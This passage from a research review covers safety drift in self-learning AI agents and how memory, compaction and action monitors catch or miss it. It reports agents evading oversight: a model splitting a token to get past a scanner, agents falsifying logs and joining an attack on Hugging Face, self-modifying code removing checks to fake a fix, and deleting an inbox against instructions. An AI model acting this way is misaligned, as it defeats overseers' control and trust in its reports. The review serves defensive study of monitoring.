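To test tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder in the first task, then be given an archive with a file path crafted to write outside that folder in the second. Across 25 such pairs and eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

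In 34.5% of all cases, the tool itself had a flaw that someone could have found by reading its code. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a necessary check. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then later applied it to medical records, where age and postcode can also identify a patient. Someone reviewing the tool when the agent wrote it would have found nothing wrong.

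Agents also adopt tools from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the projects.

The workflow experiment used AFlow. After 20 rounds of optimisation on ordinary programming problems, it produced a seemingly harmless workflow that generates three answers and picks the best. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful. Attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

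Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training, told the memory agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and added an instruction to consider safety to the workflow's selection step.

| What had changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
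| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The repairs for memory and workflow restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. A prompt to assess outside projects for safety worked better, raising the best model's refusals of malicious projects from 7.28% to 69%. Shao and colleagues also propose scanning self-made tools automatically when the agent saves them and checking them again when it reuses them, but they didn't test this.

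### Risk over thousands of tasks

Before-and-after comparisons don't show whether the risk keeps growing. Plotting an agent's violations over time doesn't settle this either, because the work may also change. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an email agent that worked through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, dating from the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations rose as the emails became more sensitive, even for an agent with no memory.

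Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the queries fixed and varied only the memory. They replayed interactions to the agent and, after every 200, saved a snapshot of its memory and gave it the same 40 queries without letting it store them. They also gave each query to the same model without memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the run with memory was unsafe, the run without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

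The violation rate usually rose as the history grew longer. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each, it reached roughly 30–50% for designs that search widely through old material. The rate for a design that keeps only recent exchanges stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the history changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove the trend, so what the agent had stored mattered more than the order in which it arrived. These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the 40 queries were chosen for having caused trouble in a pilot run. On randomly chosen queries, the rates were lower but rose in the same way.

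They also tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, where agents keep their memory in plain text files. In these tests, the agent had already written itself a note describing a routine, such as a health check, that would expose passwords if followed carelessly. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer conversations. Agents exposed the passwords more often as the researchers added more of this text, in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 exposed them on 10% of the 20 tasks on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, and no agent flagged the problem. An inspector comparing the risky note before and after would have found no change.

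### How summaries lose instructions

An agent can also become less safe when its memory loses information. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, posted that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and had then watched it delete her inbox. In *Position*, Sheth and colleagues attribute the incident to compaction, although elsewhere in the paper they write more cautiously that the agent "lost or failed to preserve" the instruction. The public accounts come from the user and the press, so this cause is plausible but not established.

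Compaction lets an agent continue a task that is too long for its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can read at once. When the window fills, the agent asks a model for a summary, discards the older text and continues from the summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex relies on this method alone, while Anthropic's Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs. If the summary omits a rule that the user stated only in her first message, the agent no longer has that rule to follow.

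Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the inbox case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They instructed the agent to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

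Chen (2026) tested the causal link more directly in *Governance Decay*. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, let each session continue, compacted its history, and then made a request that the rule forbade. With the full history in view, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of cases, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

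Models sometimes follow instructions less reliably in long texts even when nothing is missing, so Chen also edited the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each pairing had only 15 cases, but the gap is large. An audit of the model acting as the agent could therefore miss a fault in the model that writes its summaries.

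Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for norms that models tend to respect anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test built from such norms would therefore miss most of the effect. Chen also found no loss when the rule was in the system message, a block of operator instructions that the software keeps through compaction.

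Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction vary widely. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries kept 17% on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code and found that 81% of instructions survived the next compaction. The difference in materials probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories, many of which were stitched together from separate conversations on similar topics, and mostly used open-weight models to summarise the histories. In the Claude Code sessions, the largest group of instructions, about 36%, described what to build.

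Summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, and the last two kinds of loss do the most harm. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarising model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions, though not correctly. Asking for prohibitions doesn't solve this, since their summary prompt explicitly requested constraints. The Codex prompt reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also requests them.

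The losses also accumulate, because each new summary draws on the last. On a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about 0.9 rules on average and the tenth about 1.9. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. For the two models with the largest context windows, task scores hardly depended on how early the researchers forced compaction, so a developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed that the summaries had dropped rules. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not explain when they began.

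Summaries can also contain permissions and prohibitions that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared agents' summaries with a separate record of what each agent was allowed to do. Two small open-weight models invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, a colleague approved a renaming and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still presented it as approved. Chu also cites an OpenAI report on summaries produced during training that contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

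Storing rules separately from the summary works much better than asking for the summary to include them. Chen reinserted the stored rules word for word after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect instructions from the user's messages into a register, which preserved over 90% of them. But a misleading summary can still lead an agent to break a preserved rule. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule straight after compaction in the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

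### Version history, review and provenance

In the other OpenClaw case in *Position*, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to SOUL.md, a file that configures how the agent acts, and people noticed the changed behaviour only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues cite only CrewClaw (2026) for this case, so the evidence is weaker than for the inbox case, which the user described herself.

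If the story is accurate, an ordinary version history would have shortened those two weeks. Software developers already use systems that save every version of a file and show the difference, or diff, between any two. With SOUL.md in such a system, the owner could have seen the added lines the next morning and restored the earlier file. The system would not have alerted anyone, so an owner who never opened the history would still have found out from the agent's behaviour.

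A record of how an agent has changed its own code can help people find faults that don't show up in its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive linking each version to its parent. In one experiment, the researchers asked it to fix a fault in which it claimed to have used tools that it had never run. Some versions removed the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims, so their scores wrongly indicated that they had fixed the fault. The researchers discovered this because they could trace the changes in the code.

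A stricter arrangement is to review each change before it takes effect. A reviewer of the coding agent would have seen three changes. The note about skipping network tests when the suite hangs looks reasonable for a date-formatting bug. The script quick_test might also pass as a convenience. The change to the checklist, which replaces the full suite before every submission, is the most likely to draw an objection. A reviewer who saw it together with the first two could also work out where it came from.

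She needs provenance for that, a record of where each entry came from and what evidence supports it. If the note linked to the date-formatting task, she would know that nobody had shown the shortcut to be safe for login code. Provenance also allows some automatic checks. For the withdrawn approval, a program could trace the summary's claim back to the event log and find the withdrawal. Chu cites a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues (2026) in which attaching information about authority to memories sharply reduced unauthorised actions.

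Such text is hard to review. Chu's rule-based program flagged 289 claims of permission as possibly unsupported, but AI readers confirmed only 39 of them. When Chu read 60 items without seeing the AI labels, he and the AI readers agreed on 78%. This is only modestly better than chance, because most items contained no unsupported claim. Chu found an unsupported claim in 12 items that the AI readers had not confirmed.

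### Replaying a task with and without one memory

Reading a memory entry can show that it looks risky, but finding out whether it changes the agent's behaviour takes an experiment. An engineer saves the agent's state just before it acts, runs the task several times with the entry and several times without it, and compares how often the harmful behaviour occurs. If the agent skips the relevant tests in 45 of 50 runs with the entry and in 5 of 50 without it, the entry raises the rate by about 80 percentage points.

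Chu's study shows how much care this takes. Chu restored each agent to the point just after it wrote its summary, then ran the next stage four times with each version of the summary. One version was the original. Another replaced the suspect sentence with neutral filler of similar length, so that a shorter text couldn't account for the result. A control version altered a different sentence, to check whether any edit at all would change the agent's behaviour.

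For invented permissions, replacing the sentence reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu pooled these results after seeing the data, and the reduction was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. For invented restrictions, the test Chu had specified in advance found no significant effect. The agents asked for needless confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original sentence and in 119 without it. In many of those cases the system had earlier rejected a request for the wrong target, and the rest of the summary may have given the same impression. A false and alarming sentence can therefore have little effect on what the agent does.

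This also means that removing one entry at a time can miss an effect that several entries share. Once the coding agent has its note, its script and its revised checklist, deleting the note changes nothing, because the checklist still includes running quick_test. Deleting only the script might change little too, if the agent can rebuild it from the note. The engineer would have to remove all three at once to see their effect, and she would first need to suspect that they were connected.

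### DriftGuard

Replays are also slow. If an agent retrieves four memories before each of 20 actions, testing every memory once takes 80 extra continuations, and testing each three times takes 240. That may be acceptable when investigating an incident, but not while a customer is waiting for a response.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the replays in advance and trains a model to predict their results. Its aim is to detect memory drift, which the paper defines as a misleading memory diverting an agent's actions and changing the outcome of its task. The method has four steps.

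1. Before an action, a language model rewrites one retrieved memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. The agent then continues from the same state with the original memory and with the rewritten one.
2. The researchers record four yes-or-no answers. Did the rewriting change the agent's next action? Did it stop an attack that had succeeded? Did it stop a policy violation? Did it turn a failed task into a successful one? They repeat the comparison three times and take the majority answer to each question.
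3. They train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the four answers from what is known before the action, namely the task, the history so far, the memory in question and the other retrieved memories.
4. In use, this model gives each memory four probabilities, and the highest counts as its risk. If the risk exceeds a threshold, another model rewrites the memory before the agent acts on it.

Before the script exists, the coding agent's note might be rewritten as "The suite once hung on network tests during a date-formatting fix", which keeps the fact and drops the instruction. The agent would then probably run the full suite, so the answer to the first question, whether the note changed the agent's action, is yes. If there was no attack, no written policy about tests and no failed task, the other three answers are no. DriftGuard could flag the note, but only because of that first answer,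 which doesn't distinguish a change for the worse from a change for the better.

Pan and colleagues found that DriftGuard did better on all three benchmarks than leading general-purpose models that received the same information. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, DriftGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. On the hardest benchmark, it caught 55% of the harmful memories at a false-positive rate of 10%. Only about 4% of the memories in that benchmark were harmful. Out of 1,000 memories, it would therefore catch about 23 of the 41 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 96 others, so about four out of five alarms would be false. That could be tolerable if a false alarm only means rewording a harmless memory, but it would quickly exhaust a human reviewer.

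All three benchmarks consist of memories that an attacker planted. No one has shown that DriftGuard detects notes like the coding agent's, which an agent writes after a success without an attacker's involvement. When Pan and colleagues withheld the task history, performance fell clearly on every benchmark. This result matters for inspection in general, because the risk of a memory depends on the situation in which the agent retrieves it, and a reviewer who reads only the entry lacks that information.

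### Harmless entries, too many entries and unreadable weights

Two entries can also be harmless separately but cause a violation together. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that had processed two legitimate emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other granting a colleague £25,000. Its memory system condensed them into a severance range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Neither email contained an error, but nobody had authorised the promise. A replay would detect such a combination if removing either email prevented the promise, but someone would first have to notice the promise and investigate.

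Checking combinations of entries in advance is impractical. If an agent has stored 200 entries, a reviewer who spends one minute on each can check them all in under three and a half hours. Those entries form 19,900 pairs, which would take about 330 hours to check at the same rate, and the agent would keep adding entries during that time.

Checking only what the agent retrieves for the current task reduces the work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this before the agent answers. It looks for mismatches between the people and details in a query and those in the retrieved entries. It caught 97% of memory-caused violations in the medical simulation and 98% in the university one. Their other figures imply that roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical simulation and more than half in the university one. Like DriftGuard, such a monitor is more useful for triggering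 an automatic precaution, such as answering without memory, than for sending alerts for a person to review.

None of these methods works well on weights. A developer can still save every checkpoint, record which data produced it and go back to an earlier one. But the diff between two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model is a list of up to 7 billion changed numbers, and reading it won't show that the agent has learned, for example, to skip the network tests. Removing one experience is also much harder than deleting a note, because it generally means training again without that example. Comparing the internal computation of two versions can recover some of what changed. Otherwise, the developer has to test each checkpoint's behaviour, as Shao and colleagues did every ten steps, and can only find changes that the test questions reveal.

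## Watching what the agent does

An action monitor reads logs of the commands an agent issues, the files it opens and the messages it sends. These logs show which tests the agent ran, so they can reveal a habit of skipping tests that nobody could find in a list of changed weights. The monitor works the same way whether a note, a script or a round of training produced the behaviour. This suits an agent that learns, as long as the monitor can still recognise harm after the agent has changed how it works.

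### One action at a time

Many safety controls check each action separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes them as blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. This can prevent harms that take only one step, such as deleting a database.

Other harms take several steps. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails containing personal details, saves the material to a working file and sends it through an external email service. Each step has an ordinary justification, but the email includes the raw customer data. Every action can be safe in its context while the trajectory as a whole violates a safety rule.

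OpenAI reports that, during internal use, a scanner blocked a model's command because it contained an authentication token, a string that gives a program access to a service. The model then split the token into two fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared as one string that the scanner could match. The model wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so a monitor that read them would have had much better evidence than the scanner had.

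Harm through omission is harder still to catch. When the invented coding agent submits login code that has passed only quick_test, there is no single action to block, because the problem is a test the agent didn't run. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory could detect that the agent never tested the connection to the server, but only if it has some reason to check for such a test.

### SafetyDrift

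Dhodapkar and Pishori try to predict a violation before it happens, using the risk that an agent has accumulated so far. They describe an agent's state with three variables:

- data exposure, meaning the most sensitive data the agent has read, on a five-step scale from none to credentials
- tool escalation, meaning the most powerful capability it has used, on a four-step scale from reading files to using the network
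- reversibility, meaning whether someone could undo its actions fully, partly or not at all

The first two can only rise during a task, since an agent that has read a password can't undo having read it. Twelve rules then assign each of the 60 combinations (5 × 4 × 3) one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. In the customer example, the agent stays at safe while it searches internal records. Reading personal details moves it to mild, and saving them to a file that someone can still delete keeps it there. Sending the email moves it straight to violated, because the rules define the combination of sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action as a violation.

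The sequence of levels forms a Markov chain, meaning the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

To estimate the chances, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. Ten tasks involved research and communication, ten data handling, ten system administration and ten debugging. This produced 357 traces with 2,947 steps. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. Counting the transitions in 285 training traces gave these probabilities for the next step:

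| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

An agent at the mild level can reach a violation within two steps by moving there directly, by staying at mild for one step first, or by passing through elevated. The probabilities of these paths add up to 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%. Raising the matrix P to the power h gives the probability of a violation within h steps from each level. Within five steps, it is 46.3% from mild but only 29.5% from critical, because mild states occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while critical states were spread across all four task categories.

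The chain also gives every agent a 100% chance of eventually violating safety, because every level can lead to a violation and the chain has no state for finishing the task. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and they focus on the next few steps.

They then fitted a separate matrix for each category and looked for points of no return, which they define as levels from which the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. Communication tasks had two such levels, mild (85.1%) and elevated (96.9%). In data handling, the chance was between 56% and 67% from every level, and in the other two categories it stayed below 5%.

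The labels make these figures hard to interpret. The classifier flags an agent for sending an email after reading sensitive data, but it doesn't check the email's contents, so it also flags agents that carefully removed the personal details. Communication tasks usually require sending something, so a "point of no return" may often mean only that the agent has read the file and is about to do its assigned task.

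After each step, the finished monitor looks up the chance of a violation and intervenes if that chance exceeds a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared it with three alternatives on 72 test traces, 38 of which contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe traces flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords and tool names | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
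| The same, with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift warned of violations 3.7 steps ahead on average and took less than a thousandth of a millisecond per step, compared with about 600 milliseconds for the language models. But the category of the task may explain most of its success. All 100 communication traces and 80 of the 100 data-handling traces contained a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. Flagging only the tasks in those two categories would catch 180 of the 186 traces with violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces (12%), without looking at any of the agent's actions. SafetyDrift receives the category as an input, so the test doesn't show how much the Markov chain adds. The test may also be unfair to the language models, since a model that correctly judged an email to be clean could be marked as having missed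 a violation.

### When learning changes the odds

The transition probabilities describe how an agent behaved when the traces were collected. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent has a 5% chance of a violation at each step, independently of the other steps. Over a task of 20 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The agent then learns a shortcut that raises the chance per step to 10%. The chance over the same task is now 1 − 0.90²⁰, or 88%, but a monitor fitted before the change still calculates 64%. If the monitor is set to intervene above 80%, it will not stop the agent.

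The SafetyDrift experiment can't show whether this happens, because it pools all the traces to estimate one matrix per category. Dhodapkar and Pishori also ran 19 traces with Claude Haiku as the agent and found similar patterns, which hints that the task matters more than the model. But this is little evidence of how months of experience would change either model.

An operator could refit the monitor. Its accuracy at predicting the next state rose from 65.6% with 35 traces to 72.3% with 178 and then levelled off, so each refit would need roughly 200 newly labelled traces from the changed agent.

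New tools cause a different problem. If an agent writes one script that reads the customer file, summarises it and sends the result, the steps at which SafetyDrift would have given its warning all happen inside a single command. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that their classifier assigns the same risk to every shell command.

### Finding failures that nobody has named

SafetyDrift can predict only the violations its twelve rules define. Classifiers trained on examples have a similar limit. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to recognise three kinds of anomaly: failing the task, taking unnecessary steps, and carrying on when the task is impossible or already finished. They took correct trajectories, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. Knowing where each error was let them train the model to identify the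 first bad step, so that the agent could return to the point before it.

Liu and colleagues report that this detector did better than general-purpose models, which struggled to locate errors. But they created the anomalies to fit the three categories, and half of their roughly 63,000 trajectories were anomalous. The coding agent with the quick_test script finishes its task, takes fewer steps than before and stops on time. Its choice of tests is arguably a reasoning error, but a detector trained on inserted errors may not recognise a habit that has worked before.

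An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and flags those that differ, so it doesn't need a list of errors. *Trajectory Guard* is a small neural network of this general kind, built for speed. According to *Trajectory Guard* (2026), older statistical outlier detectors are fast but miss differences in meaning, while language models used as judges are accurate but take more than half a second. The network took 32 milliseconds and reached an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.94 (F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect). The benchmarks were synthetic, so the scores don't show how well the network would detect failures that arise in use.

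Analysts can also search the logs afterwards for patterns. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends simple methods such as counting messages, comparing lengths and searching for strings like "permission denied". Even a count could expose the coding agent, if someone plotted the number of tests per submission and saw it fall.

Clustering groups similar steps without categories defined in advance. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that does this for millions of steps. The system converts each step's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and then divides the embeddings into groups. A language model reads a few steps from each group and names the group. Because the model reads only these samples, a company can afford to cover all its logs.

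The simplest version of Taxi has difficulty with a learning agent's new runs because it assigns each new step to the nearest existing group without changing the groups' definitions. The coding agent's first call to quick_test would probably join the group for running tests, and a report on that group would make it look as if testing had continued as usual. Dar warns that old categories may misrepresent new data when behaviour drifts.

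Clustering also tends to lose rare events. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse biological data, clustered descriptions of failed attempts and required at least 60 descriptions per cluster, so a failure that happened ten times could not have formed its own cluster. Its 15 clusters contained only 54% of the failures, and it set three clusters aside because they captured no failure by the agents. An operator looking for hidden harm also wouldn't have the set of known failures that *OmicsBench* started with.

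A language model can instead read logs and propose categories itself. *Insights Generator* (2026) uses "scout" agents that typically read 50 to 200 traces, form hypotheses and test them on small samples. Their instructions include a useful way to find omissions, which a text search can't match directly. The scout predicts what an agent would have written if it had taken the missing step, searches for that text, and compares the runs that contain it with those that don't. For the coding agent, it could search for the usual output of the network tests and find that recent login submissions lack it. The scout would still have to identify network tests as the missing step, and a small sample may contain no clue that they matter. If 10 episodes in 100,000 are harmful, 200 traces chosen at random have about a 2% chance of including one.

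Letting a model invent its own categories also introduces errors. *LumiMAS* (2025) has a model label anomalies in its own words to capture new types of failure, and suggests clustering the labels to make them more consistent. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) warns that models may give plausible but incorrect explanations of failures, and that different methods can divide the same data into different categories. Measuring what any of these methods misses is also hard, because it requires logs in which someone already knows every failure.

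Some failures stay hidden for a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collects 22 reports of incidents in a working agent system. None of the incidents involved a visible task failure or triggered a detector, and people discovered them hours to months later. The collection includes only failures of this sort, so it can't show how common they are.

### Unusual behaviour and unsafe behaviour

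Anomaly detection works best when normal behaviour is stable and most departures from it are bad, but neither is true of an agent that learns. When the coding agent discovers a better way to format dates, its behaviour changes for the better. In an open-ended system, the novelty condition guarantees departures from past behaviour. A detector fitted at time t is an observer that stopped learning at t, so if it uses the loss in the definition as its anomaly score, its scores will keep reaching new highs even if nothing harmful happens.

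Refitting the detector on recent runs reduces those alarms but creates a worse problem. An anomaly score measures how rare a behaviour is, so a harmful habit gets easier to miss as the agent learns to repeat it. After a few hundred successful uses of quick_test, skipping the network tests is normal. The refitted detector no longer flags it, and might flag the one occasion when the agent runs the full suite.

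Some researchers try to measure change without any reference to past normal runs. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, ask how much each message still influences the next. They calculate

ε = I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S)

where S is the message a participant receives, A is its reply and S′ is the message that comes back. H is the uncertainty about S′ once S is known, and I is the part of it that A resolves. When they replaced replies with ones from other turns of the same conversation, ε fell by 87–92%, so it does respond to a broken connection. But Hafez and colleagues point out that a changed pattern can still produce acceptable answers, and that an intact one can carry out the wrong task. They haven't yet tested ε as a detector, so nobody knows its false-alarm rate.

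Comparing the agent's behaviour with what the task requires is a more promising approach. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes detectors that rely on signals such as timing, repetition or sequence from monitors that judge a trajectory against its goal or safety requirements. A monitor of the second kind could check whether the login tests exercised the server connection, which remains the right thing to check however the agent's habits change. But someone has to think of that check, and this gets harder as the agent takes on tasks for which no one has written requirements.

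### Nine real cases in a thousand alarms

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 episodes are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful episodes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful episodes and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours.

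Now suppose the agent learns several harmless new ways of working that trigger the monitor, raising the false-positive rate to 5%. The reviewers then get about 5,000 alarms for the same 9 real cases, although the agent has become no more dangerous.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. By the rule of three, a company would need more than 33,000 harmless episodes without a false alarm to be 95% confident of such a rate. In the SafetyDrift test, the monitor flagged four of the 34 safe traces.

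Starting with the highest-scoring alarms may not save reviewers much time. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms in four combinations of dataset and monitor and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of them concerned safe trajectories. True and false alarms had such similar scores that no threshold separated them well. These alarms came from benchmarks, and the false share would presumably be far higher in ordinary use, where harm is much rarer.

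Yan and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to rank alarms by how likely they are to be false. The model learns from trajectories that people have verified as safe and from unlabelled alarms. The monitor had accepted the verified trajectories, so they differ from the safe ones it wrongly flagged. To compensate, Yan and colleagues shift the safe examples towards the monitor's decision boundary. When reviewers had time to check only 5% of the alarms, the ranking found a third more false alarms than the strongest existing method. The ranking helps reviewers clear a backlog, but an agent that keeps developing new harmless behaviours will keep triggering false alarms that resemble none of the verified examples.

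### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

In July 2026 OpenAI described changes to how it monitors an internal model that works autonomously for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff observed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, including the split authentication token. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops.

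This monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. False alarms are easier to handle this way because they are spread among users, who each know what they asked for. But users also want their tasks finished, so they may be quick to approve.

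To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had started a nested coding session with a permissive option it didn't need. In another, it had explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees. In a third, it had issued a command that would have tried to kill every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. This last miss seems more serious as a failure of the monitor than its outcome suggests, because it was the timeout that prevented the damage.

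The post gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or number of replays. The replays also started from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so they can't show how well the monitor would detect a new kind of failure. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. It reports no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging to the extent that the monitor and staff would have caught it.

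### Reading the logs after the Hugging Face incident

People who investigate an incident afterwards have more time than a live monitor and know roughly what to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the logs. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

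From these they could reconstruct the order of events. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To check how complete their material was, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this sample, they estimate that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

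In METR's account, the first visible sign of trouble was an outage on 4 July, when agents overloaded an internal software repository. The resulting security investigation found that they had gained administrator access. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the repository and restarted the experiments on 7 July, and agents soon began exchanging messages through it again. METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because this was outside the agreed scope, so the report doesn't show which alarms a monitor raised or should have raised.

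In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the log, making it appear that they ran one command when a different one had run. The cases investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but an automated search had missed several of them, and METR can't exclude subtler ones. This affects every method that relies on recorded actions, since a monitor that reads a falsified command will judge the wrong action. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, often because the agent's container (its isolated working environment) had been reset.

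No one could read that much text in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents doing the analysis also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, one described a change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but could not rule it out.

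People also misread the logs. The investigators first thought PHASEONE in the messages referred to a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was usually the name of an agent.

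## Reading the agent's written reasoning

An action log shows that the coding agent ran quick_test and submitted the login code, but not why. The agent's chain of thought might show that it left out the network tests deliberately, in which case a monitor wouldn't have to detect the gap from the log alone.

Models can openly state their intent to misbehave in their written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) mentions models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" while misbehaving. This position paper, by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety groups, explains why reasoning text is informative and why it may not stay that way.

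### Why models write down their reasoning

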